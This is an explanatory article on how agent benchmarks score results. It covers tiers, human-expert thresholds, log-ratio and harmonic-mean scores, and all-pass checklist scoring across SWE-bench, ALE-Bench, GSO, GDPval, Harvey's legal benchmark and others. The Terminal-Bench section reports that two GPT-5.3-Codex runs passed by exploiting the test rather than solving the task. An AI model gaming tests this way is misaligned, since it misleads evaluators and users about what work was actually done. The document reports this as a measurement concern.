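Agent benchmarks often use a person's result as the threshold for passing. For example, an agent might pass a programming contest by beating the median contestant, or pass a software optimization task by writing code that runs as fast as an expert's. This threshold is easy to interpret, but an agent that barely matches the expert gets the same mark as one that does ten times better. Once the leading agents pass nearly every task, the benchmark can no longer rank them. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of this problem comes from the scoring, not the tasks.

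### Tiers instead of ranks

A leaderboard ranks agents even if the differences between them are due to chance. Dong and colleagues therefore sort agents into tiers, groups that the benchmark can't distinguish. They go down the ranking and start a new tier whenever an agent does significantly worse than the best agent in the current tier.

The test for "significantly worse" compares two agents task by task. Suppose both attempt the same 40 tasks. Agent A passes six that B fails, B passes two that A fails, and they get the same result on the other 32. A's average lead is 4/40 = 0.10 per task, with a standard error of 0.07. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives a t-statistic of 1.4.

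Dong and colleagues shuffle the agents' names at random within each task and recalculate the t-statistics to see how large they can get by chance. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a few pairs will look different by luck, so the researchers record the largest t-statistic among all the pairs in each shuffle. A lead counts as significant if its t-statistic is larger than the recorded value in 95% of the shuffles. The test then sets that pair aside and repeats the procedure for the rest. In simulations with ten equally good agents, this method found a false difference 3–6% of the time, compared with 11–24% for a simpler correction.

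SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing bugs in real software. In September 2024, the top ten scores spanned 19.2 percentage points and formed three tiers. Two years later, they spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier, although some tasks were still unsolved. The test can usually detect a difference of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighbouring scores was by then 1.4 points.

The order within a tier means very little. Another research group's stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches (proposed code changes). Counting rejected patches as failures reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of adjacent agents with different scores, but removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8. The stronger tests did change which agents were in the top tier. Among the 30 best agents, the group that the benchmark couldn't separate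 from the leader shrank from 23 to 5.

### ALE-Bench scored against the median human

ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests with optimisation problems, where solutions are better or worse instead of right or wrong. Its official score is a model's average contest performance, which divides the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the whole top ten fell into one tier. This result held every time they randomly redrew the set of tasks.

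Cohen's factor, from the section on cutting a score in two, roughly measures how much information is lost by using this threshold. If scores follow a bell curve and 39 out of 40 reach the threshold, the factor is 0.37, and its square is 0.14. Pass-or-fail results on 40 contests are then about as informative as graded scores on six.

Dong and colleagues tried giving partial credit to runs below the median human, using a score that rises from 0 at the level of a bottom-quartile contestant to 1 at the median and stays there. The top ten still formed one tier, because the leading models were nearly always above the median. When the researchers instead kept pass or fail below the median and gave extra credit above it, all three tiers returned.

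### Why a higher bar doesn't solve the problem

When a benchmark stops separating the best models, developers usually release a harder version. Dong and colleagues tested part of this approach by raising the correctness threshold on the same contests. They divided 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, and counted the tiers in each group's top ten.

| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task | Later models with zero on every task |
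|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Bar at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% | 73% |
| Bar tuned on earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Six bars per task | 2 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

A threshold set at the contest winner's level separates the best of the later models, but 89% of the earlier models never reach it, so it can't rank them. The third threshold, set where it best separates the earlier models, no longer separates the later ones. Setting a different threshold for each task, at a level that half the earlier models reached, also left the top ten later models in one tier.

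An example shows why each bar works only for models of a certain ability. Suppose two early models average 0 and 0.5, two later models average 3 and 3.5, and each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Bar | Pass rates, early models | Pass rates, later models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% and 60% | 99.7% and 99.9% |
| 1.75 | 4% and 11% | 89% and 96% |
| 3.25 | 0.1% and 0.3% | 40% and 60% |

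In each pair, the better model scores half a point higher on average. With a bar between the two averages, it clears the bar in eight more of 40 contests, a lead of 20 percentage points. With a bar three points away, the lead shrinks to about a tenth of one contest. A distant bar hides the difference, but no bar reverses the order in either pair, because the better model dominates the other in the sense defined earlier. A bar halfway between the pairs shows some of the difference in each, but less than a bar set for that pair would.

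Using several thresholds per task works better than using a single one because at least one is likely to be near each model's level. A graded score in effect uses every possible threshold, since the average score equals the pass rate averaged over all thresholds.

The table uses data from only one benchmark, and 63 of the later models have estimated release dates. With only 40 contests, finding three tiers instead of two also depends on how the test is calibrated. The clipped log-ratio's lead over the contest-winner bar among later models is therefore uncertain, and its clearer advantage is that it works for both groups. The comparison also leaves out the new tasks that a harder version of a benchmark would normally add.

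### The clipped log-ratio

The clipped log-ratio is the graded score that Dong and colleagues recommend. It needs two fixed points for each task: a baseline, such as the bottom-quartile contestant, and a reference, such as the median contestant or an expert. If J is the quantity that the task measures, a valid run scores

$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

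The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference. Runs that fail the benchmark's validity check get 0. The table compares this score with a pass/fail score and a linear score for a contest where the baseline is 1,000 points and the reference is 2,000.

| Contest points | Pass or fail | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,400 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
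| 4,000 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 16,000 | 1 | 15 | 3 |

Two requirements lead to the logarithm. First, the score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it can depend only on the ratio x = J/J_base. Second, credit should add up when improvements multiply, so that doubling a program's speed twice earns twice as much as doubling it once. The score f must then satisfy f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions that do are multiples of log x. Dividing by the logarithm of the reference ratio sets the multiple so that the reference scores 1.

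The linear score gives too much weight to tasks where results vary widely. On one ALE-Bench problem, for example, contest scores span four orders of magnitude. The top 5% of tasks account for 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score.

The log-ratio has a similar weakness when the reference is barely better than the baseline. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the program only 1.001 times as fast. Without a limit on scores, an agent that doubled the program's speed would score log 2/log 1.001, or 693. Dong and colleagues calculate that this task would then account for a third of the total score. The limit of 3 prevents this, and they also recommend leaving out such tasks.

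They describe the limit as a convention and report that the tiers stay the same whether the limit is 2, higher or removed. Their comparison of scoring rules contradicts this for the earlier ALE-Bench models, which form two tiers with a limit of 3 and one tier without a limit. The later models form three tiers either way.

The new score changes the number of tiers much more than it changes the overall ranking. For the later models, the Kendall correlation with the contest rating (another measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical order) is 0.91 with the median-human bar and 0.94 with the clipped log-ratio. The bar mostly hides differences between the leaders rather than misordering the whole field.

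### Where grading doesn't help

Dong and colleagues applied the same comparison to four more benchmarks. In AlgoTune, agents speed up numerical programs, and in MLE-bench they enter machine-learning contests from Kaggle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supplied a set of tasks that it officially scores as pass or fail. The table shows the number of tiers among the top ten models (or all seven for SWE-fficiency).

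| Benchmark | Runs better than the reference | Pass or fail | Capped at the reference | Credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

Giving credit for performance above the reference helps most on ALE-Bench, where pass/fail scoring no longer separated the leading models. On MLE-bench, graded scores make the ranking less clear. Passing there means winning a medal, a threshold that still separates the best models well. Kaggle's metrics can also produce a few extreme results, which add more noise than information.

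The loss on MLE-bench is larger than the tier counts suggest. Dong and colleagues also calculate a saturation index:

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

R is the first model's average lead over the fifth, divided by the standard deviation of their differences on individual tasks and multiplied by the fourth root of the number of tasks. S is close to 0 if the top five are clearly separated and close to 1 if noise could explain the gap. On MLE-bench, S rises from 0.10 with medals to 0.73 with the graded score, which corresponds to a fall in R from about 1.5 to 0.6.

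Few runs on METR's tasks beat the human reference, so there is little to measure above it. The published scores are also capped at the reference level, so Dong and colleagues could test only the capped score. It produced three tiers, the same number as pass/fail scoring.

### Terminal-Bench runs that passed equally

Some pass-or-fail tests measure a quantity but don't record it. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents carry out 89 tasks by typing commands. One task is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether the time is below a threshold.

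Dong and colleagues found 18 tasks of this kind and re-ran 13 of them, changing the tests only to print the measured quantity. Four models attempted each task three times, for 156 runs. When scored only by passes, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were statistically tied, while GPT-5.3-Codex did worse.

The three tied models produced very different results on individual tasks. All their runs passed a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while the other two models' was 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution's. On a task to recover a damaged neural network, the three models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Of all the passing runs, 69% beat the reference solution.

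The measured quantities added less to the overall ranking than to comparisons on single tasks. They showed a significant difference between four of the six pairs of models, compared with three under pass-or-fail scoring. The additional pair was Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.031), but that difference was no longer significant when Dong and colleagues compared only passing runs. Large differences on single tasks partly cancel out in a ranking if different models do well on different tasks, and three attempts per task leave a lot of noise.

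The printed quantities also helped expose two GPT-5.3-Codex runs that stood out as unusual and had passed by exploiting the test instead of solving the task. Giving higher scores for better results could therefore reward cheating more than pass/fail scoring does, unless the validity check catches it.

Most agent tasks don't measure a quantity. The other 71 Terminal-Bench tasks check for something else, such as a particular final state. Dong and colleagues also examined 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench, and none compared a quantity with a threshold. Grading such tasks more finely would mean changing their requirements. Token use can still separate agents that pass equally often. Six agents that tied on the full Terminal-Bench differed by a factor of 7.3 in median tokens per run.

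### GSO and SWE-fficiency

SWE-fficiency's official score separated the models least. Although it is a graded score, it put all seven models in one tier, while pass-or-fail scoring against the expert put them in four. The graded results for individual programs contain more detail than passes and failures, but the formula that combines them can lose that detail.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares SWE-fficiency with GSO, another benchmark in which agents speed up real software. GSO has 102 tasks. A patch succeeds if it is correct and speeds up the program at least as much as the expert's patch. The score is the percentage of successes, so a correct patch with 99% of the expert's speedup counts as a failure.

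SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks and starts with a speed ratio for each one, the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the agent makes a program three times as fast and the expert makes it four times as fast, the ratio is 0.75. The benchmark then takes the harmonic mean of the ratios r over all N tasks, counting any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}$$

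Eight submissions appear on both leaderboards, all using the OpenHands agent software with different models. The table gives their scores, with ranks in brackets. The last two columns rescore the same SWE-fficiency results. The first counts patches faster than the expert's, and the second raises the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency, official | Patches faster than the expert's | Minimum ratio 0.5 |
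|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% (1) | 0.155 (3) | 258 (2) | 0.952 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% (2) | 0.148 (4) | 259 (1) | 0.944 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% (3) | 0.225 (1) | 212 (5) | 0.904 (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% (4) | 0.102 (7) | 235 (3) | 0.888 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% (5) | 0.116 (5) | 164 (7) | 0.767 (7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% (6) | 0.106 (6) | 185 (6) | 0.818 (6) |
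| GPT-5 | 6.9% (7) | 0.157 (2) | 228 (4) | 0.867 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% (8) | 0.031 (8) | 38 (8) | 0.613 (8) |

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 model pairs, and their Spearman correlation is 0.45. GPT-5 moves from seventh on GSO to second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's scoring rule to both benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.76, though six pairs still disagreed. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to both lowered it to 0.24, with 11 disagreements. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the mismatch, and the different tasks and results explain the rest.

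With only eight submissions, one model can change these correlations a lot. GPT-5 is in five of the nine disagreements, and leaving it out raises the correlation between the official rankings from 0.45 to 0.79. Some scores are also very close. On GSO, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 28 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 27. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how many pairs would change places by chance, as Dong and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified, so some of the nine disagreements may be noise.

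### How one slow program dominates a harmonic mean

Suppose a benchmark has five programs. The expert makes four of them 4 times as fast and the fifth 1,000 times as fast. Three agents submit patches:

- Agent A makes the first four programs 8 times as fast, but its fifth patch fails, which leaves that program at its original speed. Its ratios are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0.001.
- Agent B gets 30% of the expert's speedup on every program, so all its ratios are 0.3.
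- Agent C gets 90% of the expert's speedup on every program, so all its ratios are 0.9.

Each ratio r adds 1/r to the denominator of the harmonic mean. Agent A's four good patches add 0.5 each and its failure adds 1,000, so its score is 5/1,002 = 0.005. Agent B's five ratios add 3.33 each, so its score is 5/16.7 = 0.3.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO's rule | 80% | 0% | 0% |
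| Harmonic mean, minimum 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Harmonic mean, minimum 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Clipped log-ratio | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.94 |

Agent A ranks first under GSO's rule but last under the harmonic mean with the low minimum. GSO's rule has a different weakness, because it gives agents B and C the same score even though C is three times as close to the expert.

The harmonic mean limits the reward for a good patch but hardly limits the penalty for a bad one. A patch that matches the expert's speedup adds 1 to the denominator, so even an infinitely fast program could reduce the denominator by only 1 relative to a match. A patch that achieves 0.001 times the expert's speedup adds 999 more than a match does. SWE-fficiency scores a failed patch as if it left the program's speed unchanged, so the penalty for failure grows with the expert's speedup. A failure adds 1 more than a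 match if the expert made the program twice as fast, and 499 more if the expert made it 500 times as fast.

Chen and colleagues calculated that, for each of the eight submissions, the ten worst of the 498 tasks contributed between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator. One task, with a ratio of 0.00134, made up 33.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's denominator. If the model's patch for that task had matched the expert's, its score would have risen from 0.225 to 0.34. If it had received the minimum ratio on one more task, where it had in fact matched the expert, its score would have fallen from 0.225 to 0.155, and it would have dropped from first place to third.

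This weighting makes sense for some users. Suppose every program takes one second with the expert's patch, and someone needs to run them all in sequence. A program with a ratio of r takes 1/r seconds with the agent's patch, so the harmonic mean is the expert's total running time divided by the agent's. One program that takes 1,000 seconds greatly increases the agent's total. But someone who uses only one of the 498 programs has little reason to care about the slowest one.

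Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5 to limit how much a single task could lower a submission's score. With this change, the worst possible result adds 2 to the denominator, whereas matching the expert adds 1. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs of submissions reversed order. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth.

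The new ranking is also much closer to GSO's official one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and only three pairs in a different order. Changing one constant in a graded score brought the rankings closer together than applying GSO's pass-or-fail rule to both benchmarks. With eight submissions, this could be partly luck, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that 0.5 is the right value. Using 0.5 also hides differences between weak results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median ratio was 0.497, so at least half of its results received the same score.

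Graded scores remove the cut-off between success and failure, but the evaluator must then choose how much one task can affect the total. Under GSO's rule, each of n tasks is worth 1/n of the maximum score. Under the clipped log-ratio, a task can add at most 3/n points. Under the harmonic mean with a minimum of 0.001, one failure can outweigh hundreds of successes.

### An expert's speed as a moving threshold

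GSO's rule also depends on a threshold that changes with the computer. Chen and colleagues ran the experts' patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine and checked whether each patch still met the conditions that had qualified its task for the benchmark. The patches met them in every run for 39 of GSO's 102 tasks and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498. They did so for only 11 of SWE-Perf's 140 tasks, because many of its expert patches hardly changed the running time.

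Small timing errors matter most when many results are close to the threshold. On SWE-fficiency, the five best submissions under the 0.5 minimum had median ratios between 0.95 and 1.01, close to the point where a patch matches the expert's. GPT-5.2's patches were faster than the expert's on only one more task than Claude Opus 4.6's, so a slight change in timing could reverse their order.

The expert's speed may also soon be too easy a target. Chen and colleagues compared the best of ten public submissions with the expert patch on each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose expert patches had passed every check. The best submission matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks. No single submission did so on that many, but if future agents can, a pass/fail threshold set at the expert's speed will no longer distinguish between them, as happened on ALE-Bench.

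### Ties with human experts in GDPval

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of professional work such as presentations and spreadsheets. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. The headline figure counts a tie as a success, so the threshold for success is matching the expert's work. An appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) also gives the share of clear wins and the result when graders had to choose a winner.

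| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| No ties allowed | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

The order is the same under all three rules, but GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking grows from 3.2 points to 10.2 when only clear wins count. The tie rule also affects what score counts as parity with a human. In a 2026 conference poster on *GDPval*, parity is 50% wins and ties. But if two equally good competitors tie in 21% of comparisons, as GPT-5.2 Thinking and the experts did, each wins or ties 60.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 Thinking also exceeds that level, but by a much smaller margin than it exceeds 50%.

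More recent results often give only the most generous figure, which counts ties along with wins. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported wins and ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no separate figures for clear wins. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, and Claude Opus 4.7 as often as GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude would lead on clear wins by 66.2% to 63.8%. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* avoids the human threshold by giving models Elo ratings relative to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it fixes at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856.

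## Checklists where the level changes and the order mostly holds

When an agent task has no quantity to measure, graders often use a checklist of items, such as whether a legal memo names a particular risk. The correctness score is the share of checks passed, and the evaluator decides how large that share must be for the task to count as solved. The strictest choice is all-pass scoring, which requires the agent to pass every check. Agents with a respectable average share of checks passed can score near zero under all-pass scoring, yet rank in almost the same order.

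### Three benchmarks rescored

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, collected results from 30 agent benchmarks, three of which had separate results for several checks per task. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, contains work that a law firm partner might give an associate. TheAgentCompany simulates office jobs, and τ²-bench simulates customer support (the τ in its name is unrelated to the correctness threshold). Krsteski and colleagues scored the same runs in three ways: whether all checks passed, the average share that passed, and whether at least half passed.

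| Benchmark | Agents | Checks per task | All passed | Average share | At least half | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 5 | 60 | 0.17% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 1.5 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 3.1 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |

The last column compares the agents' order under all-pass scoring with their order by average share. Krsteski and colleagues don't give a correlation for the at-least-half rule.

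The gap is largest on Harvey's benchmark because its checklists are long and, as with exact match over many tokens, every additional check is another chance to fail. The pass rate also falls steeply between the two thresholds in the table. It is 30.3% when runs must pass 50% of their checks, about 8.4% when they must pass 80%, and 0.17% when they must pass all of them.

The high correlation for Harvey is based on very few passes. Five agents attempted 1,000 tasks once each, so 0.17% is fewer than ten passes in total. With five agents, a correlation of 0.975 means that all-pass scoring tied one pair and reversed none, since a single swap between neighbours would give 0.90. But some of the other neighbours probably differ by only one pass, and a second run could easily change their order. On TheAgentCompany, seven swaps between neighbours in the list of 18 would give a correlation of 0.986.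 Krsteski and colleagues treat the correlations as descriptions of these runs, not as estimates of how scoring rules affect rankings in general.

### Why the order usually survives

The five agents on Harvey's benchmark used GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which differ widely in ability. Suppose three agents pass each check with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. Over 60 independent checks, they pass everything 55%, 4.6% and 0.2% of the time. The scores fall sharply, but the order stays the same. An agent with a higher probability of passing each check is more likely to pass at least any given number of them, so it dominates the weaker agents in the sense defined earlier.

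*Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a larger test of thresholds, in an evaluation of how well 27 models judge personality from 15-second videos. A model rates five traits, explains its ratings and answers multiple-choice questions about visible cues, such as when the speaker's expression changed. It succeeds on a video only if it gets at least half the ratings right, scores at least 7 out of 10 from an LLM judge for the explanation, and answers at least half the questions right. Kang and colleagues also tried one lower and one higher value for each of these three thresholds, which makes 27 combinations. The resulting model rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.925 to 1.000 with the default ranking.

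The 27 combinations contain at most 18 different rules because, with five traits, "at least 50% right" and "at least 60% right" both mean at least three out of five.

A correlation across models that differ widely can also stay high when the leaders change places. The models' success rates ranged from 0% to 33.5% at the default thresholds, and these large differences keep the correlation high. If the first model swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the list of 27, the correlation would still be 0.992. Kang and colleagues therefore also checked the top three proprietary models and the top three open ones, which stayed the same in 21 of the 27 threshold combinations. All six exceptions required a score of 8 out of 10 from the judge, which cut the best model's success rate to about 4.7%.

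### Floors, ceilings and close rivals

Like the contest winner's bar on ALE-Bench, all-pass scoring can be too strict to rank weaker models. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives results for 28 models on 120 private tasks from Harvey's benchmark. Most of the models passed a majority of the checks, but 13 passed no task in full. All-pass scoring ties those 13 at zero, so it can't order 78 of the 378 pairs of models.

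A lenient rule causes the same problem at the top of the scale, where Dong and colleagues found leading agents sharing a single tier. On τ²-bench, the at-least-half rule passes 98.5% of runs, so an agent that attempts all 375 tasks once fails about six on average. Differences between agents would then depend on a few runs.

By November 2026, models had improved enough that all-pass scoring separated the leaders on Harvey's benchmark better than the average share did. The table shows eight models from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which also uses 120 private tasks.

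| Model | Tasks passed in full | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | 95.5% |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 96.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 19.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 17.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 94.6% |

Scores in the first column span almost eleven percentage points, while those in the second span less than two. With 60 checks per task, Gemini 4 Argon misses about two on average and GPT-6.2 Astra about three, and this small difference has a large effect on the chance of missing none. Failures also cluster in certain tasks. If they were independent, Gemini 4 Argon would pass every check on only about 10% of tasks.

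Muse Ember ranks fifth by checks but second by tasks, so its failed checks must fall in fewer tasks than those of Muse Wonder Full. But its lead of 1.7 points over Muse Wonder Full could be chance, since it equals two tasks out of 120 and the standard error of each pass rate is about four points.

Adding one requirement can affect the order more than moving the threshold. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a task scores zero if the agent's work contains a hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Muse Spark 1.3 passes 96.0% of the checks, the most among the top 15 models, but averages 1.68 such hallucinations per task and ranks tenth. GPT-6.2 Astra averages 0.06 and ranks second, ahead of Muse Wonder Full by 15.0% to 13.1%. Vals AI, which doesn't apply this rule, has Muse Wonder Full ahead by 23.3% to 16.3%. The two evaluations also use different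 judges and different software to run the agents, so the hallucination rule may not explain the whole reversal.

### Bank-World

When models score closely, which one ranks first can depend on both the judge and whether attempts get partial credit. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In half the tasks, the model gets a single instruction. In the other half, it works with a simulated manager who supplies information and changes instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times. An attempt earns credit for the share of requirements it meets, but it scores zero if it fails a mandatory one. A full pass means meeting every requirement.

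GPT-6.1 Sol was the main judge, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts for comparison. Both were also among the models tested. The table uses the main judge's grades except where a heading names Opus.

| Model | Single instruction, average score | Single instruction, full passes | With manager, average score | With manager, average score (Opus as judge) | With manager, full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
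| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 0.439 | 0.465 | 42.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0.510 | 0.571 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 0.538 | 0.566 | 44.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 0.426 | 0.422 | 36.5% |

On the single-instruction tasks, Gemini ranks second by average score, but Opus ranks second by full passes. Gemini scored above zero in 105 of its 200 attempts and Opus in 88, but Opus got full marks 84 times and Gemini 77. Gemini had 28 attempts with partial credit, averaging 0.91, and Opus had four, so the two pass-rate curves cross near the top of the scale.

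On the tasks with a manager, Opus leads on full passes whichever model judges. It also leads on average score when Sol judges, but Gemini leads by 0.005 when Opus judges. Compared with Sol, Opus scored Gemini 0.061 higher on average and itself only 0.028 higher, so it didn't favour itself over Gemini. The judges agreed on 96.4% of their individual verdicts on these tasks, but a single disagreement about a mandatory requirement can turn a high score into zero.

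None of the differences on the tasks with a manager is large enough to rule out chance. The 95% interval for Gemini's average, for example, runs from 0.387 to 0.631. The changes of leader show that these models are too close for 25 tasks to separate them.

### The case for strict scoring

In *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) defend all-pass scoring on the grounds that a mostly correct legal report may be of little use. One of their tasks asks for a report on contract clauses that could affect a $458 million acquisition, and its checklist has 57 items covering nine legal issues. They argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because the missing ones could change the price or be discovered after the deal closes.

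In an example from Rupawalla, an agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. In 15 attempts it paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much, because it left an unpaid debt out of the calculation. A checklist with proportional credit would reward the agent for the correct total, although two partners received less than they were owed.

Proportional credit also rewards guessing. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a marking scheme that gives less credit for partial knowledge than proportional scoring does, but more than all-pass scoring. Since 2025, most subjects in Vietnam's high school graduation exam have included questions with four statements to mark true or false, each question worth up to one point.

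| Statements judged correctly | Official marks | Proportional credit | All-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

One biology question from 2025 shows how a hereditary syndrome and blood groups run in a family. The four statements are:

- the population has at most eight combinations of the two traits;
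- one family member produces two types of egg or sperm cell for these traits;
- another member's traits come from one of five possible genotypes;
- a certain couple's first child has a 22.5% chance of having both the syndrome and blood group AB.

All four statements are true. A candidate who accepts the first three and rejects the last gets 0.50 points instead of 0.75. Accepting the last one too would add another 0.50.

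A candidate who flips a coin for every statement averages 0.50 points under proportional credit, 0.31 under the official scheme and 0.06 under all-pass scoring. Nguyen and colleagues see the official scheme as a way for an institution to avoid rewarding knowledge that it can't rely on.

Compared with proportional credit, the scheme lowered the marks of all eight models tested, by 0.020 to 0.159 points per question. Only one of the 28 model pairs changed order. Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B (93.5% against 92.6%) but earned slightly fewer points per question (0.881 against 0.884), because its errors were spread over more questions.

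Nguyen and colleagues also calculate that switching from proportional credit to the official scheme lowers Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th to the 77th percentile of human candidates on the 2025 history exam. The human marks come from the official scheme in both cases. Proportional credit would have raised most candidates' marks too, so the model's standing might have changed much less if everyone had been marked the same way.

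The scheme can also reward luck. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B judged 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements correctly in the four questions. A fixed pattern of answers, chosen without reading the exam, got 2, 4, 1 and 4. Both got 11 of the 16 statements right, but the model earned 1.75 points and the fixed pattern 2.35. All-pass scoring would have widened the gap, giving the model 0 and the pattern 2. Strict marking lowers a guesser's average score, but with only four questions it can still rank a guesser above a model that judges most statements correctly.

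### What near-zero scores hide

The main objection to strict scoring, as to exact match, is that it hides progress. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) points out that a final verdict of success or failure "reveals little about partial progress". An agent could go from passing 30% of Harvey's checks to 80% while its all-pass score stayed at zero. Grupen and colleagues don't rely on all-pass results alone, since they suggest using individual check results to train agents.

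*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint slides, rejects a rule that gives zero if any critical check fails. In its example, an agent added a missing circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place and didn't update a related diagram. The rule would give this attempt the same score as doing nothing. *PPT-Eval* gives partial credit instead, which makes sense for slides that a person will correct but is harder to justify for a payment that has already gone to the wrong account.

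Strict scoring also magnifies grading errors. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the requirements that an agent has met. Flawless work then loses about one point of its average score, but with 60 checks it has a 55% chance of passing them all. The tasks that Krsteski and colleagues ran had between 23 and 194 checks. At the same error rate, flawless work would pass 79% of the time on the shortest checklist and 14% on the longest.

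Faulty checks have an even larger effect, because a check that no agent can pass makes the whole task impossible. According to Vals AI, Harvey removed 17 such checks from its 120 private tasks. If each was in a different task, no agent could have passed more than 86% of the tasks. The same 17 checks would have lowered the average share of checks passed by less than one point, assuming the private checklists are about as long as the public ones.

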